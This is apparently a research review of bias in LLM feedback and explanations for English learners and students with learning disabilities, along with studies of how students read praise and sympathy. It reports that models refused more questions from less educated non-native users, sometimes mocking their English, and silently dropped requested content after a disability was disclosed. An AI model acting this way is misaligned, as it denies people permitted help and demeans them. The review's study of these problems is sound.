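Names changed the feedback, but their effects were smaller and less consistent than those of explicit labels, and often noisy. Black names increased words typical of the "Black" label. Names that were not White or not male also modestly increased words typical of the "learning disability" and "unmotivated" labels.

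The models probably use a similar friendly and simplified style for several groups. They are unlikely to have inferred learning disabilities from these students' names, which contain no information about that. The reason may not matter much for a student called Lakisha, who could get a little of the treatment that a learning disability label attracts without having the disability or the label.

A model can infer more about language from a name. When the researchers explicitly described a student as Hispanic, seven of the words that became typical of the feedback were also on the English learner list: "formal", "English", "language", "vocabulary", "verb", "sound" and "remember". The overlap is only a rough guide, but the models seem to have treated ethnicity partly as a sign of poor English, even though many Hispanic students have spoken English all their lives. It is much less certain that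 the name "Juan" alone would have the same effect. Removing names before an essay reaches the model is easy and probably worthwhile, but it is likely to prevent less harm than removing labels.

### Hints in the student's circumstances and writing

*BAIS* (Mishra, 2023) summarises an experiment by Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac in which ChatGPT scored identical student writing paired with different descriptions of the student. Mentioning race raised scores in general, but scores did not differ significantly between students described as Black and as White. They did differ significantly when the descriptions only implied race, with some students described as poor or attending public schools and others as wealthy and attending elite private schools.

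Warr and her co-authors interpret this as implicit racial bias. It could instead be class bias, because income and type of school indicate a student's class regardless of race. Under either interpretation, a model can pass an audit that uses the official label but fail one that uses facts correlated with it.

Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *GenAI is Racist. Period*, put the hint inside the writing. They wrote a short passage as an imaginary seventh-grader getting ready to study, with misspellings such as "focuz" and "suplies". In one version the student warms up with classical music, and in the other with rap. Five models scored and commented on each version 50 times.

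The classical version scored higher with every model, by between 0.1 and 2.2 points out of 100, but only GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 1.7 points was statistically significant. The early 2024 version of Claude Opus wrote comments at a grade 9.2 reading level for the classical fan and 8.3 for the rap fan, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. None of the other four models showed a significant difference in reading level. Gemini's comments were at a slightly higher reading level for the rap fan, according to the table in Mishra and colleagues' paper, although they write that the pattern was the same in every case.

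This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. It rests on one passage and one pair of words, and a seventh-grader may be better off with comments at the lower reading level. The prompt also requested "highly personalized feedback" but gave the models only the student's grade, so a taste in music was one of the few details they could use to personalise it. But the method would be easy to adapt. A letter about community service could mention translating for a grandmother at the clinic in one version and reading to her in the other. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for English learners.

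Most essays contain no planted hint, so it also matters how much ordinary writing reveals about the student. Tan and colleagues cite Kwako and Ormerod's *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (2024) for the claim that LLMs can infer who wrote an essay. Kwako and Ormerod trained XLNet, an older language model, to score essays from PERSUADE, the collection that Tan and colleagues also used. The model's internal states and separate versions trained for the purpose could both predict students' demographic groups, but only weakly. Current models are far more capable and may well do better, but even if a model can guess a student's group when a researcher asks, that would not prove that it does so while writing feedback, or changes its advice as a result.

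### Weak English and worse answers

A student who writes weak English may get worse help even if the model infers nothing about who the student is. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with 190,911 English versions of real requests for writing help. People had sent the original requests to chatbots in Chinese, and an LLM translated each one into English several times, at different levels of skill. One of the worst versions begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

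The translations varied from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, "language use" (grammar and sentence construction) and "mechanics" (spelling, punctuation and capitalisation). Thirty-four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered the same sample of 5,000 versions. Another LLM then rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5.

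The models did not copy surface mistakes, so a badly spelled request still got a well-spelled answer, but bad spelling made the answer less useful. Content and mechanics had the largest effects on answer quality, while vocabulary and grammar had smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues left organisation out of this calculation because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions. They suggest that content and mechanics determine how clear a request is, and that better grammar adds little once the meaning is plain. In another comparison, of requests with similar meanings, organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers.

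Each one-point improvement on a dimension went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the answer. Going from the bottom to the top of the most influential dimension would therefore correspond to a gain of about 0.4 points. That is modest on a five-point scale, but by the paper's estimates it about equals the gain from using a model a hundred times larger.

Requests with thin content, loose organisation or a narrow vocabulary also tended to get answers with the same weaknesses, at least from the three smaller models used for this part of the work. If this carried over to essays, a student with an undeveloped argument would get undeveloped comments, the opposite of what the student needs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that higher-level qualities matter more than surface mistakes. That conclusion fits the results on style matching better than the quality ratings, where spelling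 and punctuation were among the strongest influences.

These results may not apply to most feedback tools, because the company or the teacher writes the instructions in fluent English and the student's English appears only in the essay. The experiment is closer to a student asking Khanmigo for help in their own words.

The other problem is that the LLM that rated the answers was given a fluent translation of each request instead of the version the model had answered. This is a good precaution for most tasks because it stops clumsy English from directly influencing the rating. But the tasks did include editing or critiquing a text, and for those tasks it could make the ratings less accurate. A model that corrected "intoduction" in the text would seem to be correcting a mistake that wasn't there, and might get a lower rating for a valid correction.

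### Why real essays are hard to interpret

Essays by actual English learners differ from other essays, often in grammar and vocabulary, and some deserve different comments. This complicates comparisons of the feedback that real students receive, but not label swaps.

Adjusting for an essay's overall score only partly accounts for differences in the writing itself. With that score held constant, Tan and colleagues still found some small but statistically significant links between the feedback and students' true characteristics, which they regard as consistent with models inferring those characteristics from the writing. But one essay can earn a 4 for a good argument with poor spelling and another a 4 for a weak argument with perfect spelling, and a competent teacher would comment on them differently. If English learners more often write the first kind, their feedback will differ on average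 even if the model does not infer that they are English learners.

Earlier evidence on real essays comes from the Feedback Prize, a series of competitions in 2021 and 2022 to build models that assess student writing. In *Analyzing Bias in Large Language Model Solutions for Assisted Writing Feedback Tools*, Baffour, Saxberg and Crossley (2023) checked how accurate the winning models were for students of different races, poorer students and English learners. Models that identified the parts of an argument, such as claims and evidence, showed minimal bias. Models that judged how effective those parts were showed moderate bias. This makes sense, since evaluating a claim takes more judgement than finding one. Evaluation is also closer to giving feedback. These models classified passages and did not write comments, but winning models have since become part of educational tools, according to The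 Learning Agency's *Revolutionizing Student Writing with AI-Powered Feedback*.

Checking accuracy is better than comparing how much criticism each group receives, because it tests whether the model's verdict matches a human's on the same essay. But it treats the human verdict as correct. If the raters undervalued good arguments in clumsy English, a model that learned to do the same would look accurate.

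Learning disabilities are even harder to study this way. Some affect only mathematics and don't show in an essay. Dyslexia often affects spelling, but so do haste, youth and writing in a second language, and a student with dyslexia who uses a spellchecker may hand in an essay with no spelling errors. If a model seems to treat these students' essays differently, it may be responding to something unrelated to the disability.

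A better experiment would vary the English and keep the argument the same. Researchers have done this outside education. Dal News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes work at Dalhousie University in which ten open-weight models judged prospective tenants, neighbours and roommates from 260 sets of sentences. Each set expressed the same meaning in four varieties of English. The researchers found that models could associate the varieties with different stereotypes.

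A researcher could take an English learner's essay, correct only the spelling and grammar, and submit both versions for feedback. The original should get more corrections but no fewer comments about evidence or reasoning, because those are the same in both versions. If it did get fewer, the model might have given less ambitious feedback, or spelling corrections might have taken the place of other comments. Either way, the student would have lost advice about the argument because of mistakes in the English.

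## Do models simplify for disabled students and language learners, and when does that help?

Many models write more simply for students described as disabled, and some have given worse answers to people who write poor English. Simpler wording can help these students if the feedback still requires the same thinking, but most of the research measures only the wording.

The audits in this section tested explanations of school subjects, solutions to exam problems and answers to factual questions, not comments on essays. A comment on an essay asks the student to do some of the thinking that an explanation would do for them. A simpler explanation of exchange rates may teach the same lesson in easier words, but a simpler comment may ask for a shorter sentence instead of a better reason. So the audits can show whether models write differently because a student has a disability, and whether the "shorter"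 and "easier" that Tan and colleagues found under the learning disability label occur only with essays, but not what a comment on an essay would leave out.

### Choosing a text and writing one

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, ran the first large audit of this kind, using nine models and a collection of more than 17,000 explanations. The prompt told the model it was a teacher and named one of 27 student characteristics, which covered race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income.

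In one task, the model chose among ready-made explanations of a subject at three or five levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote an explanation itself, and the researchers estimated the reading level by averaging three formulas. The best known of these, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, is

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Cutting two words from the average sentence lowers the result by about 0.8 of a school grade if the average word length stays the same. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so a wrong explanation can score as high as a right one. The scores did rise with the level requested in the prompt, however. GPT-4o's explanations came out at about grade 7 for a "child", grade 13 for a "college student" and grade 20 for an "expert".

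The two tasks gave opposite results for disability. When GPT-4o chose among news articles, it gave harder ones to "physically disabled" and "neurodivergent" students than to "able-bodied" and "neurotypical" ones. When it wrote the explanation, it used simpler language for the disabled students. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed the same reversal. Writing a feedback comment is much closer to writing an explanation than to choosing an article, so a vendor that tested its model only by having it pick a difficulty level could easily miss this simplification.

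The headline bias scores are a poor measure of how large these differences are, because Weissburg and colleagues rescaled the results within each category, such as disability or religion. Under their formula, the labels in a two-label category would always score +1 and −1, whether the gap between them was a tenth of a grade or five grades.

The prompt also told the model to choose a level "based on your estimation of their abilities". The only information it gave about the student was the word "neurodivergent", so the model could either assume an average student or base its estimate on the label. A teacher given this instruction would probably ask to see some of the student's work.

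### How much simpler?

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) used fuller descriptions and reported the gaps in school grade levels. They invented 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States. Each profile combined gender, income, type of college, location and disability with country-specific details such as caste or race. Four models then explained maths and science problems to each imaginary student. The disability entry was either "Disabled" or "Able-bodied", so the results are not specific to learning disabilities.

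The largest disability effect appeared when GPT-4o-mini explained problems from India's engineering entrance exam to the American profiles. The explanations had an average reading level of grade 11.33 for non-disabled students and 10.57 for disabled students. The difference of 0.76 grades is 0.38 of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.38). If the reading levels follow a bell curve, an explanation for a non-disabled student would be harder than one for a disabled student about 61 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. A student would be unlikely to notice this in one explanation. The effect was smaller for the Indian profiles (*d* = 0.25).

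A further experiment by Gupta and colleagues comes closer to showing deficit framing. It used only profiles of students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, which admit students through that same entrance exam, one of the most competitive in the world. The model was explaining problems from an exam these students had supposedly already passed, but the average reading level of its explanations was still 11.38 for students without a disability and 10.70 for those with one. Describing a student as "disabled" lowered the reading level even though the profile contained strong evidence of ability.

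Not every model simplified its explanations for disabled students. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote slightly harder ones (*d* = −0.15 on maths problems with the Indian profiles). Qwen 2.5-32B wrote slightly harder explanations for disabled Indian students and slightly simpler ones for disabled American students. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini simplified for disabled students in nearly all conditions. The abstract describes the bias as consistent across all four models, which is fair for income but not for disability. Gupta and colleagues also argue that switching tools would give students no meaningful recourse, but it might for a disabled student.

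As in the essay experiment, the prompt invited some adaptation. It asked for an explanation "suitable for this student's background and learning level", but the profile was the only information it included about that level.

One pair of explanations in the paper shows that reading level is a poor guide to an explanation's quality. Qwen explained a circuit problem at a reading level of 18.7 to a wealthy, able-bodied city student at an elite institute, and at 8.4 to a poor, disabled rural student at a state college. The simpler explanation began with what a lamp and a capacitor do, and hit its length limit before reaching the answer. The missing answer was a much clearer loss to the student than the ten-grade difference in reading level. The harder explanation reached the correct answer of 60 degrees, but it calculated the capacitor's voltage by subtracting 100 volts from 200, which is wrong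 for alternating current (the figure should be about 173). Its higher reading level came from longer words and sentences, not better physics. The two students also differed in wealth, location and college, so the gap can't be attributed to disability alone.

### What disappears from a technical answer

Upadhyay and colleagues tried to measure the loss of content directly. They asked five open-weight models 500 demanding questions in ten subjects, from art to physics, with and without a mention of the user's disability. Of the 26 disclosures they used, ten were single sentences placed before the question, such as "I have dyslexia", and sixteen were earlier requests in the same conversation, such as a blind user asking for help with a screen reader.

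In one example, a user asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which economists use to price financial options. Without a disclosure, the model derived it. When the user mentioned a screen reader, the model instead compared an option to an insurance policy and offered to go through the mathematics if the user wanted. Screen readers can read equations aloud, so this answer was no use as an accommodation, and it left out the derivation the user had asked for. In another example, a user who codes by voice asked how a blood pressure drug works and got a full technical answer. The reading level rose slightly, from 14.5 to 14.8.

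The content score compares each answer with the control, meaning the answer to the same question with no disability mentioned. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines four kinds of loss:

content score = 0.45 × notation + 0.30 × coverage + 0.15 × terminology + 0.10 × connectives

"Notation" is the proportional drop in equations and symbols. "Coverage" is the share of the control's rigorous sentences that have no close match in the other answer. "Terminology" is the drop in technical terms, and "connectives" is the drop in words such as "therefore". A separate tone score rises when an answer contains more analogies, phrases such as "simply put", direct address to the reader, wording that underestimates the user, or unrequested offers to adjust the level. An overall index weights content at 60 percent and tone at 40 percent.

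The average content score was 0.34, and Upadhyay and colleagues stress that its confidence interval excludes zero. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because most parts of the score count losses and ignore gains. Suppose a model answers the same question twice with no disability mentioned, using "therefore" and similar words 10 times per thousand words in one answer and 8 times in the other. If the first answer is the control, the loss is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. If the second is the control, the result is 1 − 10/8, or −0.25, which the formula replaces with 0. These average to a loss of 0.1, although nothing about the user has changed. Coverage has a similar problem, since two good answers to one question will rarely contain all the same sentences.

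Upadhyay and colleagues generated one answer per condition, with a setting that lets the wording vary at random, so some unknown part of the 0.34 is noise. They did not correct for this by generating a second answer without the disclosure, scoring it against the first, and subtracting the result. The connectives score also suggests noise, since it was 0.495 in medicine, the subject where the answers otherwise changed least. The paper proposes that a well-behaved model should score about zero when the user has a physical or sensory disability, but a model with any randomness in its answers would fail that test, however fairly it treated disabled people.

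Two other results do not have this flaw. The first is that the Flesch-Kincaid level fell by an average of 0.855 grades, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.2. This average includes rises as well as falls, so random variation should cancel out. In the second, 100 people with some background in the subjects compared pairs of answers without knowing which was which. They judged that the control gave better access to the knowledge requested in 82.4 percent of trials and the disability version in 3.6 percent, with no preference in the rest. Chance would have split the preferences about evenly. The paper does not explain how the researchers selected the pairs, and if they favoured pairs with high scores, 82.4 percent overstates the problem.

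The sixteen longer disclosures put an everyday conversation before the technical question, while the control had no earlier conversation. A chat about phone settings might make the next answer less formal even if it didn't mention a disability. The longer disclosures produced larger effects than the single sentences, which fits this explanation as well as it fits bias. A fairer control would have included an earlier request unrelated to disability.

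For students with learning disabilities, the most relevant comparison is between cognitive disabilities (including dyslexia, ADHD and autism) and physical or sensory ones. Noise is also less of a problem in this comparison, because random variation should inflate both groups' scores about equally. The content scores differed by 0.013, which could easily be chance. The tone score was 0.029 higher for cognitive disabilities, meaning the responses were slightly more patronising, and this small difference was statistically reliable.

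Even the difference in tone could come from the model following users' wishes, since some of the cognitive disclosures included a preference for literal instructions or small steps. The cognitive group also included intellectual disability, which is not a learning disability, and Upadhyay and colleagues did not report results for dyslexia separately.

In their results, physics had the highest content score of any subject but one of the smallest drops in reading level, because the models removed equations and left sentences about as long as before. An audit that relies on readability formulas could therefore miss a tool that cuts the difficult part of an answer.

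The researchers also tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, and found similar cases. But they used only 66 combinations of question and disclosure, chosen because the open-weight models had done badly on them, so the results show that the problem can occur in the newer models but not how often it does. Among the open-weight models, GPT-OSS had the lowest overall index, at 0.160, compared with 0.263 for Gemma. The GPT-OSS family was also the exception to the pattern in the audit by Gupta and colleagues. This may be a coincidence, since a model whose answers vary less would score lower for that reason alone, but it is another hint that the choice of model matters.

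### Language learners

No audit of explanations seems to have used the American label "English learner". The closest equivalent is the medium of instruction in the Indian profiles, which recorded whether a student was taught in English or in Hindi or another regional language. Three of the four models wrote simpler explanations for students not taught in English, with a *d* between 0.14 and 0.26. For GPT-4o, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The figures for income go up to 0.81, although Gupta and colleagues describe the effect of medium of instruction as the largest single effect in the Indian data.

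The label "English learner" is a little more informative than "disabled". A student who learned physics in Hindi may well read English more slowly, and Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English could help. Making the physics easier too would be a mistake, since being taught in Hindi has no bearing on how much physics the student knows. Reading levels cannot distinguish simpler English from simpler physics.

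Models can also answer a student in the wrong language. Weissburg and colleagues found that all the models often answered in Spanish when the prompt described the student as Hispanic, although the prompt was in English and they answered everyone else in English. A recent arrival from Honduras might welcome this, but it makes the explanation useless to a student who speaks only English.

Accuracy is easier to judge than simplification, because a wrong answer helps nobody. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. Of these questions, 817 targeted common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography came from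 a non-native English speaker. On the science questions, Claude and Llama showed a similar drop, though the evidence was weaker, and GPT-4 showed no clear drop.

Results were worst for users with both poor English and little schooling. Claude refused to answer 10.9 percent of their questions, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. It refused 3.8 percent for a non-native speaker with a doctorate, so imperfect English alone made almost no difference to refusals. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Some of the mockery imitated broken English.

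However, the biographies were close to caricature. The astrophysicist with a doctorate introduces herself with "my English, not so perfect, yes?" and the less educated man lives in a small Russian village, where he fishes and repairs old cars. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the results. When they used biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students in the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences between countries. Claude did worse for the Iranian students, but on the misconception questions it did better for the Chinese students than with no biography. These students were highly educated and wrote good English, so this more realistic test did not cover language learners.

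The paper came out as a preprint in June 2024 and appeared at AAAI, a large annual AI conference, in January 2026. By then all three models were out of date. The paper's results are good evidence that a model can treat people this badly, but not that current models do.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which poorer English led to somewhat worse answers, is newer, and it avoids caricature because it added no description of the user. The translated requests preserved the original meaning about equally well whatever the quality of their English, so garbled meaning probably does not explain the drop. The effects were much milder than mockery or refusal. Still, Zhou and colleagues point out that after a weak first answer, the user needs extra time and effort to get what a fluent speaker got at once. A student who receives one set of comments on an essay, with no chance to reply, cannot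 make up the difference even with extra time and effort.

### The case for simpler feedback

Despite these audits' findings, research on students with learning disabilities suggests that a tool should not ignore disability altogether, because many of these students benefit from shorter, plainer and more explicit feedback.

Part of the reason is working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. A fluent writer spells most words without thinking. A student who has to work out how to spell "community" has less attention left for the argument, and may forget how the sentence was going to end while writing the beginning. In a small experiment published in 1987, Charles MacArthur and Steve Graham had fifth- and sixth-graders with learning disabilities compose stories by hand, on a word processor and by dictation. The dictated stories were longer and better.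 The students had more to say than their written work suggested, which is a good reason not to judge their ideas by their spelling.

Reading feedback uses working memory too. A student who reads slowly and receives twelve comments, each with two clauses and an unfamiliar term, has to decode and remember them, decide which matter, and find the places in the essay they refer to. Many students would correct the easiest errors and stop. They may well revise more after two plain comments than after twelve thorough ones.

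Explicit strategy instruction is the best-supported way to teach these students to write. The teacher names the steps of a writing task, demonstrates them while thinking aloud, and gradually reduces help until the student can do them alone. Karen Harris and Steve Graham developed the best-known version, self-regulated strategy development, for students with learning disabilities. In a 2014 meta-analysis of writing interventions for such students, Amy Gillespie and Graham found that strategy instruction raised writing quality by about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect for education research. Setting clear goals raised it by a little under 0.6.

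One of these strategies, DARE, is for persuasive essays: develop a topic sentence, add supporting ideas, reject an argument for the other side, and end with a conclusion. It simplifies the advice to four words, which are much easier for a student to remember than a page, but it keeps the counterargument, which many teachers would consider the hardest part of the essay. By contrast, the feedback that Tan and colleagues collected when the student was labeled as having a learning disability moved away from argument.

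Some evidence also supports making specific requests. In a 1995 experiment, Steve Graham, Charles MacArthur and Shirley Schwartz asked fourth- to sixth-graders with learning and writing problems to revise their work, giving some the general goal of making it better and others the specific goal of adding information. The students with the specific goal made more changes of substance and produced better revised papers. An instruction like "make it better" is shorter, but the student has to work out what would improve the paper.

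None of this is direct evidence about software. Strategy instruction takes weeks of teaching and practice, and a margin comment cannot replace it. No published trial seems to have compared how students with learning disabilities revise the same drafts after simplified and ordinary LLM comments. Averages also hide large differences between students. A student whose disability affects only arithmetic does not need easier comments on an essay, and a student with dyslexia who listens to the comments through text-to-speech may have no trouble with long ones.

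Keeping feedback short also makes the choice of comments more important. A tool that makes twelve comments can use eight on spelling and still have four for other problems, but if it makes only two and both are about spelling, the student gets no help with the argument. Vendors who shorten feedback for these students therefore need to decide what it must always include.

### Accommodation and modification

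Simpler feedback can be an accommodation, which keeps the student's goal, or a modification, which changes it. Extra time, text-to-speech and dictation are common accommodations. Asking for one paragraph when the rest of the class writes five is a modification.

Whether a change is an accommodation or a modification depends on the purpose of the task. For example, a spellchecker is an accommodation when students are learning to argue, but a modification when they are learning to spell. A tool therefore needs information about the assignment's purpose to adapt its feedback properly, and a student's label as disabled or an English learner does not provide it.

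Some students need modifications. In US schools, the student's IEP team, which includes the parents, decides on them and reviews the plan every year. When a feedback tool omits requests for evidence because the prompt mentions a disability, it modifies the assignment without anyone having decided to, and probably without anyone knowing.

The difference is easiest to see in a single comment. Take the eighth-grader's claim that students have no time for compulsory volunteering, and suppose the school requires ten hours a year. A typical comment for a student with no label might be this invented one:

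> Consider adding specific evidence to support your claim that students lack time. You should also address the counterargument that ten hours a year would be manageable, even for students with family responsibilities.

By the Flesch-Kincaid formula, this is at about grade 12.4, well above the level of an eighth-grader. The student has two things to do, which are to find evidence and to answer an objection. An accommodation keeps both:

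> You say students have no time. Add facts that show this. Some people may say that ten hours a year is not much, even for students who help at home. Answer them in your essay.

The reading level is now about 1.6. The sentences are shorter and "counterargument" has gone, but the student still has to find evidence and answer the same objection. Now compare a modification:

> Great start! Your reasons are clear. Try to split this into two short sentences so that it is easy to read.

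This scores about 1.7, almost the same as the accommodation, but it contains no request for evidence or for an answer to the objection. An audit based on reading level would flag the last two comments as equally simplified. To tell them apart, an auditor has to list the tasks each comment gives the student and compare them with those in the original. The same check would work on a real tool, including one prompted to change the format of its feedback but not the content.

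Teachers, textbooks and exams will keep using the word "counterargument", and a student who never sees it in feedback will be at a disadvantage when it appears in an exam question. English learners have the same problem with academic vocabulary. Adding one short sentence to the simplified comment solves this: "This is called answering a counterargument."

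## How do students read praise and hedged advice?

Students can take praise as a sign that the teacher thinks they have little ability, especially when the work was easy or a classmate did just as well and got no praise. When advice is hedged, a student who is still learning English may not realise the teacher wants a change. Both praise and hedging are polite, but praise for weak work can suggest low expectations, while a hedged suggestion implies that the writer can decide what to do.

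Nearly all the research on how students read praise and hedged advice concerns human teachers, and in much of it people react to an imagined classroom. It gives reasons to expect certain reactions to an LLM's comments, but it does not measure those reactions.

### Praise for easy work

In the standard experiment, introduced by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and his colleagues in 1979, people read about two students who get the same results. The teacher praises only the first student when both pass an easy test, and criticises only the second when both fail a difficult one. Many readers conclude that the teacher thinks the second student is more able.

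The usual explanation is that a result depends on both ability and effort. Teachers tend to praise effort, so praise suggests that the praised student tried hard. If the other student got the same result with less effort, that student must have more ability. A simpler explanation is that teachers praise results that are better than they expected, so praise for an ordinary result reveals a low expectation.

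Children can also take praise as a sign of lower ability. In *You did incredibly well!*, Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023) asked 63 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 about pairs of students who had each answered seven out of ten questions correctly. When the teacher told one student "You did INCREDIBLY well!" and the other "You did well!", 79 percent of the children judged the first student less smart. When one student got modest praise and the other got none, 76 percent judged the praised student less smart. But most of the children also thought the praised student had worked harder.

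In a review of earlier experiments, *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame* (Kaspar and Stelz, 2013) reports that children under nine do not draw this conclusion and that it becomes more common between 13 and 18. A second-grader will probably be pleased by "Great job!", but an eighth-grader is old enough to be suspicious of it.

Children may read praise as a sign of low ability without reasoning about effort. *Conceptions of ability and the interpretation of praise, blame, and material rewards* describes an experiment with 79 students in grades four, six and eight. Praise lowered judgements of ability among those who understood that needing more effort to get the same score implies less ability. But many children assumed that the praised child usually did worse, which fits the explanation based on expectations.

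Many people do not show this effect. Kaspar and Stelz cite several earlier experiments in which an average of 64 percent of participants showed it. In their own experiment, with 141 people aged 11 to 96, only 43 percent thought the teacher rated the praised student as less able, and 47 percent thought the opposite. Participants who attributed the teacher's behaviour to ability mostly thought the teacher rated the praised student lower, while those who thought the teacher liked that student mostly thought the teacher rated the student higher.

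Feedback software often lacks the conditions that produce the effect. In the standard test, people compare two students with equal results. Kaspar and Stelz also note that the person giving the praise must know how able the student is. Students who read comments alone on a laptop can't compare them with a classmate's, and they may assume that the software has no information about who they are. The effect would be more likely if students compared screens with classmates or knew that the tool had access to their school records.

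A little evidence comes from real lessons. Kaspar and Stelz describe a 1981 study by Tacke and Linder in which teachers praised some students, but not others, for the same answers to memory questions. Over twelve lessons, the unpraised students came to think better of their memory, unlike those who were praised.

Tools should keep praising students. *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002), a review of the research, concludes that sincere praise is particularly good for motivation when it credits things the student can control, encourages independence, builds a sense of competence without much comparison to others, and sets attainable standards. "Great start!" does almost none of this. The eighth-grader who argued against compulsory volunteering would get more from a comment like "Mentioning little brothers works well, because students can't just skip looking after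 them." This tells the student what worked and why, so the student can do it again.

### Sympathy after failure

Sympathy can have a similar effect when a student does badly. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologist Sandra Graham had sixth-graders fail at a puzzle task, and the experimenter reacted with sympathy, anger or neither. Children shown sympathy were more likely to blame their failure on low ability, and those shown anger were more likely to blame a lack of effort. *The Message Behind Teacher Emotions* (2019) reports a similar pattern in two more experiments, one about another student's failure and one about the participants' own.

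Students who take a teacher's pity as a sign that the teacher thinks they have low ability are often right. In *Teacher communications and student interpretations*, 60 Israeli primary school teachers described how they would respond to a failing student. They were more likely to express pity and offer help if the student had low ability, and to express anger if the student had not tried. LD OnLine, a website about learning disabilities, gives the example of a teacher who hands a child a sticker despite a failed quiz.

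The best-known experiments on comforting feedback are in *It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math* (Rattan, Good and Dweck, 2012). In one experiment on who gives such feedback, 95 undergraduates read an article presenting maths ability as either mostly inherited or mostly developed, then imagined teaching a seventh-grader who had scored 65 percent on a test. Those who had read that ability was mostly inherited were more inclined to console the student, and somewhat more inclined to do things like assign less homework, because they believed the student could not improve much.

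Rattan and colleagues then tested how students respond by asking 54 university students to imagine scoring 65 percent on a calculus test and meeting the professor. In every version, the professor called the student talented in general and, out of care for the student, promised to stay in touch. One group read only that. In the "comfort" version, the professor added that not everyone is a "math person" and promised easier tasks and fewer questions in class. In the "strategy" version, the professor suggested new study methods and perhaps a tutor, and promised harder tasks and more questions in class.

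In *Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck*, Bonilla (2025) repeated this experiment with 54 Stanford undergraduates. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Comfort | Strategy | Care only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's expectations and investment, original | 3.86 | 5.69 | 4.68 |
| Professor's expectations and investment, replication | 3.58 | 5.58 | 5.49 |
| Student's motivation, original | 3.33 | 5.26 | 4.45 |
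| Student's motivation, replication | 3.03 | 5.50 | 5.34 |

The comfort group also expected lower final grades than the strategy group, by about 10 percentage points in the original experiment and about 15 in the replication.

In the original experiment, students thought the professor expected more of them after strategy feedback than after a simple expression of care, but Bonilla's replication found almost no difference. Neither experiment found a significant difference in motivation between those two groups. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that the comfort message discourages students, but little evidence that strategy advice motivates them more than a simple expression of care does.

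Bonilla's replication had two flaws. She opened the survey earlier than she intended, and 45 of the 54 participants answered before she could make a small change to the information sheet. She also had to reconstruct some materials because the original authors did not reply. Neither problem is likely to explain such large differences.

A bigger limitation is that the comfort message combined consolation with easier work, so the experiments cannot show which of them caused the harm. Warmth alone was not the cause, since the care-only group received it too. The combination matters for deficit framing because the comments Tan and colleagues collected under the learning disability label also paired encouragement with simpler advice. But "Great start! Let's try shorter sentences" is much subtler than a professor telling a student that not everyone is a maths person, so its effect is probably smaller.

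The participants in both experiments were students at selective private universities who imagined having taken a test. An eighth-grader with a learning disability might react more strongly against comfort, after years of hints about low ability, or might welcome it. The original experiment has still been influential. Washington University in St. Louis cites it when advising instructors to combine challenging feedback with expressions of confidence in the student. Catherine Good, a co-author, put it first among the studies of explicit feedback in a review meant to guide the design of a feedback tool for teachers (Good (2024), in *Gates AI Equity Initiative Literature Review*).

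*Teacher attributions of student failure and teacher behavior toward the failing student* found that teachers' anger was associated with a tendency to give up on helping the student improve. So even if students read anger as "you could do better", harshness doesn't show that a teacher expects a lot, and the students' reading doesn't show that a blunter feedback tool would be more respectful.

In *Here, let me do it for you*, Sierksma and Brummelman (2025) gave children the correct answer, a hint or no help. Both kinds of help modestly reduced how competent children felt and how much they liked the task. Feedback on an essay is less likely to single a student out, because the whole class expects it. Still, the finding is a reason to let students request extra hints instead of automatically adding them for everyone labeled as having a learning disability or as an English learner.

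### Wise feedback

Wise feedback combines criticism with statements that the teacher has high standards and that the student can meet them. Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross tested it in 1999 as an answer to what they called the mentor's dilemma. A White teacher who criticises a Black student's work may seem prejudiced, but withholding the criticism leaves the student without guidance on what to improve.

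In experiments, Black and White university students received critical feedback on their own work. When the feedback contained only criticism, Black students saw the reviewer as more biased than White students did, and were less motivated. When the reviewer also mentioned high standards and assured the student that they could meet them, Black students responded as positively as White students. Adding praise for the student's performance worked less well, and so did mentioning high standards without the assurance. The assurance matters because high standards alone could suggest to a student that the reviewer thinks they will fall short.

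David Yeager and colleagues tested the idea in a school in 2014. Teachers marked seventh-graders' essays with ordinary criticisms, and the researchers attached one of two notes from the teacher to each essay. The first note said the teacher was giving comments because they had very high expectations and knew the student could reach them. The second said only that the comments were feedback on the paper. About seven in ten Black students revised their essays after receiving the first note, compared with under a fifth after the second. Among White students, the shares were nearly nine in ten and about six in ten. In a second experiment, where every student had to revise, the first note led to better final drafts.

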